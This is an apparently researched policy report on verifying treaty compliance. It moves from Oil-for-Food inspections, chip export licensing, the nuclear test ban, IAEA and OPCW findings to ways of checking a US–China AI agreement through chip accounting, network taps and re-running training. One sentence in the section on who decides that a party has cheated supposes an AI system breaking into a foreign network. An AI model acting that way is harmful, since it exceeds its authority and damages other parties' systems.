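The UN ran a much larger scheme in Iraq from 1996 to 2003. Iraq was under sanctions for invading Kuwait, but it could sell oil if the buyers paid into an escrow account that the UN controlled. The UN used the money to buy food, medicine and other supplies, and it paid the supplier of each consignment only after an inspection company confirmed that the goods had reached Iraq. Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil and bought $34.5 billion of goods, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, led the committee, which investigated the programme for the UN.

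Lloyd's Register, a British company, had the inspection contract first. In 1998 the UN invited new bids, and Cotecna, a Swiss family firm, won by offering inspectors at $499 a day when Lloyd's was charging $770. Cotecna kept the contract until the programme ended.

Cotecna also employed Kojo Annan, the son of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. When the *Sunday Telegraph* asked about this in January 1999, Kojo told his father that he had left the company. But Cotecna kept paying him $2,500 a month until February 2004, under an agreement not to work for its competitors. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Second Interim Report* (2005) describes how Cotecna hid the payments by sending them through other companies, one of which belonged to a friend of Kojo's. The monthly payments add up to about $150,000, but PBS's *Former Fed Chairman Volcker Discusses U.N. Oil-for-Food Scandal Report* gives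 a total of up to $485,000 over five years.

The committee found no evidence that Kofi Annan had influenced the award, and not enough to show that he knew Cotecna was bidding. Cotecna won because its bid was the lowest. But UN officials had not asked it for the questionnaire and financial statement that their own rules required. These might have revealed that the company was short of money after losing big contracts in Pakistan and Nigeria. Officials also took no account of a Swiss criminal investigation of its chief executive, over payments allegedly made to benefit the family of Benazir Bhutto, Pakistan's former prime minister, in order to win a preshipment inspection contract.

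The UN's inquiry into the Annan connection lasted one day. The committee called it inadequate and thought Cotecna would probably have lost its contract renewals after a proper one. In April 2004, the day after the Security Council welcomed Volcker's inquiry, Annan's chief of staff gave an assistant permission to shred three years of his files. He said they were only copies, which the committee did not find persuasive. Annan later accepted responsibility for the criticism, according to UN News' *Annan stresses ‘vital importance’ of UN reforms in wake of Oil-for-Food report*.

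None of this proves that Cotecna certified goods that had not arrived. The *Second Interim Report* covered how the company won and kept the contract, and did not assess the quality of its inspections. The final report did find that someone had bribed an inspector from Saybolt, the company that checked the oil.

Most of the money went missing in ways that an inspector at the border would not have seen. Iraq made suppliers pay it fees for "inland transportation" and "after-sales service", which they could recover by raising their prices. An inspector counting sacks of wheat would still have found the right number. The kickbacks affected the contracts of 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers. Together with surcharges on oil, they brought Iraq $1.8 billion in illicit income from the programme. Iraq made about six times as much, $10.99 billion, by smuggling oil outside the programme, where the inspectors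 had no authority, according to ReliefWeb.

### Checking exported AI chips

No company inspects AI chips for the United States and China jointly. The closest arrangement is the system the United States uses to control chips that it allows companies to export.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, began to consider sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and similar chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an outside laboratory to certify that the chips in each shipment are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. The laboratory can test a sample that it picks itself. This resembles preshipment inspection, except that the seller's government demands the check and the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory has to be American,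 do the tests in the United States and have no stake in the sale beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify it "at any time and for any reason".

The test measures what the chips can do, but not how the buyer uses them. BIS relies on the exporter to certify that no military user will get access, and on the buyer to screen its own customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that this will work, because buyers can move chips after import and hide behind shell companies. It also notes that sending the chips through an American laboratory lets the United States collect a 25% tariff.

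Chinese officials reportedly worry that chips taking this detour through the United States could have hidden vulnerabilities, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. An American laboratory's certificate would do little to reassure them. By mid-May Washington had licensed about ten Chinese buyers, but no H200s had shipped, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026).

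Checks on how buyers use chips have gone further in the Gulf. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, in Saudi Arabia, has a supercomputer with American chips, and its export licence sets conditions on their use. The Commerce Department approved the American consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal as the "third-party security consultant" there. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) describes the checks such a site needs. Someone has to screen users before they log in, count the chips by serial number, approve each project and stop trained models from leaving without permission. The paper lists the consultant among the operator's costs, so the operator presumably pays a firm that needs Washington's approval to keep the job.

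Alvarez & Marsal sells this service and wants it to become a regular part of American export policy, an interest the paper discloses. Its main evidence is that the Saudi supercomputer and the systems of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, perform well under strict controls. This is good evidence that a data centre can work well under the controls, but it does little to show that a consultant would notice a breach.

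The paper is more useful on what the checks cannot yet do. A consultant can learn what customers are computing only by seeing their data, which breaks confidentiality, or by inferring the work from the machines' activity, which engineers can only partly do. Approved customers might also resell access. Setting up the controls takes one to three years, and few people have the necessary mix of skills. A consultant at a licensed site also can't see chips that never went there. The paper cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

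The US government can change the terms at any time. In November 2025 it let G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips if they met security and reporting requirements (US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). In July 2026 it allowed G42 to receive such chips without a licence, but this permission lapses after 270 days unless G42 becomes an American company, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*.

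The rules became stricter for others. Since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to supply chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in an American measure of processing power, which works out at roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres and exporters to investigate their customers themselves, including who owns them, although they have an interest in not investigating thoroughly.

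### When to trust a paid inspector

An inspection company has a reason to pass a bad shipment if it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose. Let b be the gain, d the chance that someone finds out and L the company's loss if they do. Honesty pays when:

d × L > b

Suppose an exporter offers an inspection company $200,000 for a false report, either openly as a bribe or quietly as future business, and the company would lose $3 million in damages and contracts if caught. If a second inspector rechecks one shipment in 20, the company's expected loss is $150,000, so lying is profitable. Rechecking one in ten raises the expected loss to $300,000, which is more than the exporter's offer.

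How a laboratory is chosen and paid mostly affects b. An exporter that chooses its own laboratory can reward a lenient one with more work, even without a bribe. Having someone else pay a fixed fee, or choosing the laboratory by lot, would remove most of that temptation. BIS instead tries to make L large through the threat of disqualification, after which a laboratory loses all of this business. The exporter then has to find another laboratory before BIS will resume case-by-case review of its applications.

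Liability also raises L, but nobody has settled it in the chip case. *Verifying the Stack* leaves open how to divide responsibility among the chip's manufacturer, the operator, the consultant and the host government. Reputation restrains a company only if it has future business to protect. Cotecna was a poor risk because it was losing contracts and short of money when it made the lowest bid. A buyer that always takes the lowest bid may well end up with such a company.

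These incentives keep an inspector honest towards whoever can punish it, which in the chip case is the US government. BIS calls the laboratories independent because they have no ties to the manufacturers. But a Chinese buyer has no say in choosing the laboratory, and the Chinese government could not dismiss the laboratory if it suspected tampering.

Inspection companies could do similar work under an agreement between the United States and China, but both governments would need equal power over them. Each government could appoint one company, and the two companies could test the same randomly chosen chips and compare results. The governments could pay the fees into a joint fund in advance, so that neither could stop the work by withholding money. The agreement would also need a deadline after which an inspection would go ahead even if one company had not turned up.

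## Who decides that a party has cheated?

A customs office knows what to do when an inspection company reports that a cargo is short, but governments that suspect each other of breaking a treaty have no equivalent. Someone has to produce data, such as a seismometer reading or a soil sample, then draw a finding from it, for example that a tremor was a nuclear test. Someone also has to decide how to respond, whether with sanctions, withdrawal from the treaty or nothing at all. People tend to call all of this "verification", but in the main international systems different bodies do different parts of it, and governments have kept for themselves much of the judging and nearly all the decisions about how to respond.

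| System | Who produces the data | Who draws the finding | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | A monitoring network run from Vienna | Each government for itself | Each government, until the treaty takes effect |
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | A board of 35 governments | The board, then the UN Security Council |
| Chemical weapons in Syria | OPCW inspectors and laboratories | An OPCW team, since 2018 | The OPCW's members, or the Security Council |
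| North Korea sanctions, until 2024 | A UN panel of eight experts | The same panel | The Security Council |

### The same data for everyone

The CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that prepares for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, does the least judging. Its network will have 337 facilities when complete, of which 307 had been certified as of February 2026, according to CTBTO (2026). The full network will include 170 seismic stations, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories that analyse the samples.

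A data centre in Vienna works out where and when each event happened and how large it was. It also filters out events that look like earthquakes or ordinary blasting, and scores how well each event fits the filter. But it doesn't declare any event a nuclear test. The treaty's text (CTBTO, 2023) leaves "final judgements with regard to the nature of any event" to the member states, which all get the same raw and processed data. A government without its own seismologists can ask the centre to help identify an event, but the analysis counts as the government's, not the centre's.

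The treaty does provide for a collective judgement. Any member could ask for an inspection, and a council of 51 members would have 96 hours to decide. At least 30 would have to vote in favour, so 22 members could block an inspection by abstaining, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The treaty's inspectors would report facts, the council would consider whether anyone had broken the treaty, and the full membership could suspend the offender's rights, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the United Nations. None of this is available yet, because the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not.

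### Twenty years of practice

Governments trust the data partly because their own scientists designed the system together. But *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) describes how Soviet and American scientists in the late 1950s split along national lines over what the instruments could do and how to read the results. In 1958 experts in Geneva discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts. The Soviets estimated that it would leave 20 larger tremors unexplained each year, and the Americans estimated 100, according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025).

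Console, an Italian seismologist who took part in the later work, dates the change to 1973, when two young Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, came out of another one-off meeting of experts convinced that only a permanent group with a clear mandate would make progress. In July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War and several neutral countries. Its job was to specify a network of stations, the means of sending data between countries, and the centres that would process the data. Governments could decide later whether the result was good enough for a treaty.

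The Group ran three worldwide trials. In 1984 the stations mostly sent short summaries of each signal over the weather services' telecommunications network. In 1991 they also sent full recordings, which four experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed. The last trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype centre in Arlington and ran until 2000, after which the work moved to Vienna. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre's reviewed bulletins listed 99,212 events.

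Nearly all the signals in these trials came from natural earthquakes, so the countries could practise without accusing anybody. *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) credits the Group with keeping the idea of a full test ban alive when few governments wanted one. The end of the Cold War probably did more to produce the treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, but negotiators already had a tested design when the politics changed.

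### Two tremors near Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its test ban obligations. DiNanno said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", that is, setting off the device in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock.

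The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that its network had picked up nothing resembling a nuclear test when the explosion was supposed to have happened (CTBTO, 2026). He added that the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Five days later China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited the finding without mentioning this limit and argued that it "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026).

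On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary at the State Department, said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 km away, at China's Lop Nur test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Floyd then confirmed that the network had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The coordinates he gave for them are about 60 km apart, though such weak signals are hard to locate precisely. He said nobody could confidently determine their cause from this data alone.

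Floyd's two statements are compatible, because a signal can be real and still too faint to classify. But the first was easy to read as an acquittal, and Li read it that way. Floyd would have done better to begin with the two tremors and the limit, and not say what the tremors resembled.

Independent scientists did not settle the matter either. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, told NPR that the wave pattern fitted an explosion, but a natural event was possible because only one station had recorded it. An ordinary explosion of that magnitude would equal perhaps tens of tonnes of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 American study which found that decoupling in rock could make a test look 20 to 40 times smaller. A signal that looked like 20 tonnes might therefore have come from a test of 400 to 800 tonnes.

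Both governments had a motive for their interpretation. President Trump had said the previous October that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with others, and evidence of a Chinese test would help justify that. Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, told the disarmament conference that the treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in disputes like this, among other tools, but that these can't be used until it enters into force. The United States and China are both among the nine countries preventing that.

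The two governments have since moved the argument to private talks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

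### A verdict by vote

IAEA inspectors go further than the CTBTO's data centre, because they report whether a government's declarations match what they find. The agency's head passes their findings to a Board of Governors of 35 member states, which votes on whether the country is in "non-compliance". If the Board finds that it is, the agency's statute directs the Board to report the case to the UN Security Council.

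Under the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report a government to the UN Security Council without proof of a weapon, if the agency "is not able to verify" that no nuclear material has gone to weapons. A government that keeps inspectors out can therefore be reported even if nobody finds anything. This is a sensible rule, because a government that was cheating could otherwise protect itself by blocking inspections.

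Still, the members of the Board are governments, and political considerations can affect how they vote. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a little uranium and separated a little plutonium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Inspectors reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment work for 18 years, but the Board did not call this non-compliance until September 2005. It referred Iran to the Council in February 2006, by 27 votes to 3. Much of the difference is defensible, since the South Korean quantities were tiny and the government cooperated. But the delay over Iran had more to do with British, French and German efforts to negotiate a settlement than with the evidence.

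A referral can also produce no response. In June 2011 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the UN Security Council for secretly building what was very likely a reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007. Russia and China, which could each have vetoed any sanctions, opposed the referral, and the Council took no action.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed so that no country could veto the return of UN sanctions. Any country in the deal could complain of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. The rule prevented a veto, but it could not make two large trading partners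 enforce sanctions that they rejected.

### Naming the culprit in Syria

For its first two decades, the OPCW did not say who had used chemical weapons. In March 2019, for example, its investigators concluded that a chemical attack had taken place in Douma, but they had no mandate to assign blame, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* notes.

The Security Council had tried to fill this gap in August 2015 by creating the Joint Investigative Mechanism with the OPCW. Russia supported the investigation at first but rejected its findings once they blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for some attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The investigators blamed Islamic State for others. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed a one-year extension that 11 of the Council's 15 members supported, according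 to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. Two days later the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed a second American draft on 16 November, and the investigation ended the next day.

Russia complained that the investigators had not visited the attack sites and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence. Britain's ambassador replied that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its ally. Both countries may have been right. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*, Egypt, which abstained, also wanted site visits, and Ethiopia voted for the extension despite its doubts about the latest report.

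Supporters of the investigation then took the question to the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, China, Iran and Syria were among those against. Russia argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave the staff no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame.

The new Investigation and Identification Team has issued five reports, which attribute six attacks to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. It blamed another attack, at Marea in 2015, on Islamic State. The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court's, and it cannot make a final finding that a country has broken the convention, which is left to the members. The process is also slow. The first report came out in April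 2020, three years after the attacks it covered, and the members took another year to suspend Syria's voting rights.

The latest report offers a partial test of the Russian objection. Assad's government never let the team in, but the new one gave it full access and official documents, according to OPCW (2026). The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people. It drew on 53 witness statements and more than 15,600 files. The team reached the same kind of conclusion with access as it had without it, which is some evidence that its earlier methods were sound. That evidence is not conclusive, because this was a different attack and the new government has an interest in blaming the old one.

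### The panel that Russia closed

The Security Council set up a panel of seven experts in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions against North Korea, and added an eighth in 2013. The panel included a Russian and a Chinese expert, so its reports were hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, while 13 members voted for it and China abstained. By then the panel had begun to report on evidence that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

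In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries announced a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto this team, so the evidence has kept coming. But the evidence now has much less authority, because the 11 members are the United States and its allies or close partners, and no Russian or Chinese expert signs the reports. A government that doubts American intelligence has little reason to trust these reports more than an American one.

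Russia could close both the panel and the Syrian investigation because each needed the Council to renew its mandate regularly. The IAEA's Board and the OPCW's team don't need this renewal, which is probably a large part of why they have survived findings that powerful members disliked.

### A power bill with two explanations

Suppose the United States and China have banned training runs above a compute threshold, and meters show a large data centre in China drawing steady power day and night for three months. The operator says it is serving users. Demand from users usually falls at night, while a training run keeps the chips busy all the time, so the steady load looks suspicious. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with jobs that customers don't need immediately, so the operator could be telling the truth.

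Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of sites doing a banned run would show such a load, and so would 30% of honest sites. The reading is then three times as likely if the site is cheating. An American official who thought there was a 40% chance of cheating would raise it to 67%. An official from a third country who started at 5% would go up to only 14%. Both are being reasonable, and sending them the same data would not make them agree.

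Better evidence would bring the two officials closer to agreement. If inspectors then found records that were 20 times as likely at a cheating site as at a compliant one, the American would be 98% sure of cheating and the other official 76% sure. The choice of judge matters most when the evidence is weak, and evidence about what chips were computing may often be weak.

Daley argues that before signing, the parties would have to agree on how large a hidden run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. They would also have to agree on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides assess contested evidence, keeping its methods secret but publishing its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

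Copying the CTBTO would be easiest. A third party would give both governments the same data on power and chips, and neither could accuse the other of doctoring it. But an ambiguous case would probably end as the Lop Nur dispute has, with each side repeating its own reading. Copying the IAEA would require a board that can outvote the accused. The board would need members from other countries, because one with only American and Chinese members would deadlock. Referring a case to the Security Council would be useless, because both countries have a veto there.

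The parties could instead borrow the idea of a default outcome from the 2015 Iran deal. If the operator did not produce adequate records within, say, ten days, the other side could exceed its own limit by as much compute as the suspect site could have used. Nobody would have to rule that a party had cheated. An innocent operator could still keep its secrets, but the rival would then be allowed to train more. A government might raise false alarms to gain extra compute. The test ban treaty deals with a similar risk by letting its council charge a country for a frivolous inspection request or suspend its right to make more, and an AI agreement could do the same.

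The decision would also have to be quick. A test ban inspection may last up to 130 days, long enough for a four-month training run to finish. Daley similarly argues that any system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

AI incidents raise a different question from banned training runs. If an AI system breaks into a foreign network, everyone may agree that the break-in happened but disagree about who or what was responsible, as in Syria. The OPCW's team took years to name those responsible, while a government deciding whether to retaliate may have only hours. Giving both sides the raw logs immediately would probably help with that decision more than a careful verdict later.

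## What would an AI inspector need to see?

Inspectors could check compliance with an AI agreement using evidence ranging from satellite pictures to the inside of a finished model. Evidence from closer to the model usually proves more about compliance, but it also exposes more of what a developer wants to keep secret.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, distinguish four ways to break a rule on large-scale AI work. A government could:

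- declare a training run but describe it falsely
- describe a run truthfully and hope that nobody notices it breaks the rules
- do undeclared work on chips that inspectors know about
- do the work on chips that inspectors don't know about

A cheat will choose whichever of these methods inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch the first three 90% of the time and the fourth 20% of the time, a well-informed cheat would use the fourth and face a 20% chance of being caught. Better checks on the first three would not raise that chance.

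### Satellites, sales records and chip counts

Satellite pictures give away few of the inspected country's secrets, because other governments already take them without asking. A data centre with 100,000 chips like the H200 needs about 140 megawatts of electricity, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes, so the size of its substation and cooling equipment gives a rough idea of how many chips the building could hold. Records from the electricity company would narrow the estimate but would also reveal how busy the site is. Neither the pictures nor the records would reliably find a site that a government had tried to hide, or a training run spread over many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite pictures as a supplement, though they add that hiding a data centre takes builders and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

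For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Inspectors could compare factory sales with the chips they find, much as nuclear inspectors balance a plant's accounts, to check whether a country has roughly the number of chips it declares. The comparison would also show which companies are buying chips and how fast they are expanding.

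The opening balance would leave out smuggled chips, though. Epoch AI estimates that mainland China has 660,000 of them, which together could do about 5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days at full speed, enough for 50 runs of 10^26. They presumably belong to many owners, but inspectors would have to find most of them before the accounts were of much use. Beijing would also have to give inspectors access to the records of its own chip factories.

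Inspectors would need to enter sites to count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, these inspections could start almost immediately with current technology. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.) A count would prove that declared chips are where they should be, but it would also reveal the number and type of machines and the layout of the site. Baker and colleagues think governments could accept disclosing who owns which chips, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

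Chips could also reveal their location by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within five thousandths of a second can be at most 500 km from the server. But the reply can be trusted only if the key the chip signs it with stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection to keep that key from a determined government.

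### Meters and network taps

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can measure the chips' activity. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a much smaller group of chips can answer a user's question. Data traffic between machines is therefore probably a better clue to training than electricity use, which an operator can keep steady by running other jobs.

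Scher and Thiergart suggest going further by restricting the traffic. For example, each group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside, fast enough to send text to users but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the equipment but not see any code. An operator that said it was only serving users, like the one with the suspicious power bill, would lose little by accepting this limit.

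Power readings expose little beyond how hard a site is working. A network tap, which copies a sample of the data passing between chips, could expose parts of the model itself. Baker and colleagues therefore want both governments to vet the devices and to let only a small, agreed amount of information out of them. Taps are useless if the operator encrypts the traffic and keeps the key. To capture all the traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign some hardware next to the chips. Precise power measurements might need a sensor for every chip, or millions in total.

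Engineers have begun to test this. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computations on a rack of H200s. Amodo builds verification equipment, so it stands to gain if governments want it. At another company, Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. Lucid's arrangement, by contrast, is a good one because the people who decide how to test the equipment did not make it. Both projects are thousands of times smaller than a leading data centre.

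### Doing part of the work again

An inspector needs the operator's records to learn which model a site was training and whether the declaration was true. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, the developer keeps the code, the data and intermediate results of the training run. The inspector picks a random stretch of the run, repeats the computation on a computer both sides trust, and checks that the result roughly matches the recorded one.

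The trusted computer can be fairly small. Repeating 1% of a 10^26-operation run would take 1,000 chips about 12 days at full speed, or about a month at 40% of full speed.

Re-running a training job gives only an approximate match, because the numbers can differ slightly between chips, or even between runs on the same chips. In some experiments this variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. A model's answers to users are easier to reproduce, because an operator can make them come out exactly the same with little overhead. However, a developer might fabricate records that pass a simple re-run, and researchers are still working out how to prevent this.

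Re-running a declared job gives the best evidence of what it did, but it requires the records that are most dangerous to share. These include the weights, training data and code, which are nearly everything a rival would want. Neither government would hand them to the other's inspectors, so the method depends on a neutral data centre, or on cryptography or sealed hardware that could replace one.

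### The compute that nobody can explain

A successful re-run shows that a logged job took place, but the log may leave out other jobs. Compute accounting is a way to look for them:

unexplained compute = what the chips could have done − what the verified jobs needed

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. In 90 days they could do about 7.8 × 10^26 operations. If inspectors can't explain 5% of this, the site could hide a training run of about 4 × 10^25 operations. If they can't explain 15%, it could hide one of about 1.2 × 10^26, which is above the compute threshold in Biden's order. These are upper limits because they assume the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, the 15% gap could hide a run of only about 5 × 10^25.

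The same percentage of unexplained capacity can hide a larger run at a larger site. At a site with a million chips, inspectors would have to account for all but 1.3% of the capacity to rule out a hidden 10^26 run at full speed. A run is also easier to hide if it is spread over more time. If the government with 100,000 chips could spread its secret run over a year, it would need to hide only about 3% of its capacity.

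Much of the error comes from not knowing how efficiently the chips worked. According to Baker and colleagues, chips achieve anything from below 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the job and the equipment. A declared run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations would take the site 43 days at 40% of top speed and 58 days at 30%. An operator that achieved 40% but persuaded inspectors it was 30% would have two weeks to spare on the whole site, enough for another 5 × 10^25 operations. Inspectors could guard against this by always assuming 40%, but then an honest operator that reached only 30% because its engineers were less skilful would have two weeks it could not explain. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such operators technical help, but recognise that this would transfer technology to a rival.

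Power meters provide a second estimate, because a chip uses more electricity when it does more work. But the relationship varies with the type of work, the chip and its cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, for example, the speed of training varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which is about the total error that inspectors could tolerate on a million chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes using accounting to check whether AI companies have slowed down as promised. Each company would log all its computing jobs and sort them into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In one of the paper's examples, 64% of compute goes to research that improves capabilities, 19% serves customers and 7% is idle. An auditor would need to confirm that the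 7% really was idle, because 7% of the compute from the 100,000 chips above would be over 5 × 10^25 operations.

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, since companies would be under great pressure to get around it. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, but nobody has yet tested this on a company trying to cheat. Their scheme also relies on legal penalties for executives who make false reports, which would not deter a government hiding its own project.

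### Models that need less than the threshold

Even perfect accounts would be of limited use if a developer could build a leading model with less compute than the threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had typically been too high. A rule requiring developers to declare runs above 10^26 operations would therefore have missed most of this year's Claude models.

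backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26. One reply points out that Anthropic's most capable models may still have used more. If so, a threshold would have caught the models that matter most, at least for now.

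The disclosure also makes the accounting gap more worrying. A 5% gap at the invented site left room for 4 × 10^25 operations, which might be enough to train a model close to the frontier. Governments could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations, but inspectors at that site would then have to account for all but 1.3% of its capacity.

Compute is still worth counting, because developers also use it for the experiments through which they learn to train efficiently. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A government that hid 4 × 10^25 operations could train a leading model with them only if it already had efficient methods from its own research, theft or published papers. An agreement that limited all research computing, not just the largest runs, would cover the experiments too.

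Another option is to limit how good the models are, however much compute their training used. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers often express loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words.

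Better pretraining methods would lower a model's loss even without extra compute, so a limit on pretraining loss would catch some advances that a compute threshold misses. But loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. An inspector would also have to test the raw model from before the second stage, and the developer might never release that version.

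### Asking the people who work there

Employees know things that meters can't measure, such as who ordered a job and why. Large AI projects also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out data centre builders and suppliers.

Suppose each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 100 people know, there is a 63% chance that at least one will report it. If the government can limit the secret to ten people, the chance falls to 10%. The real chance would depend heavily on how loyal or frightened those people were, and an engineer in either country who exposed a secret state project would probably risk prison.

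Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees should regularly visit an office controlled by the inspectors. All visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower by how long they stayed. Employees would review declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The two governments would agree on the permitted questions in advance, because engineers who know enough to expose a violation could also reveal valuable training methods. This evidence may weaken over time, since developers are automating more of their research and fewer people may need to know about any one project.

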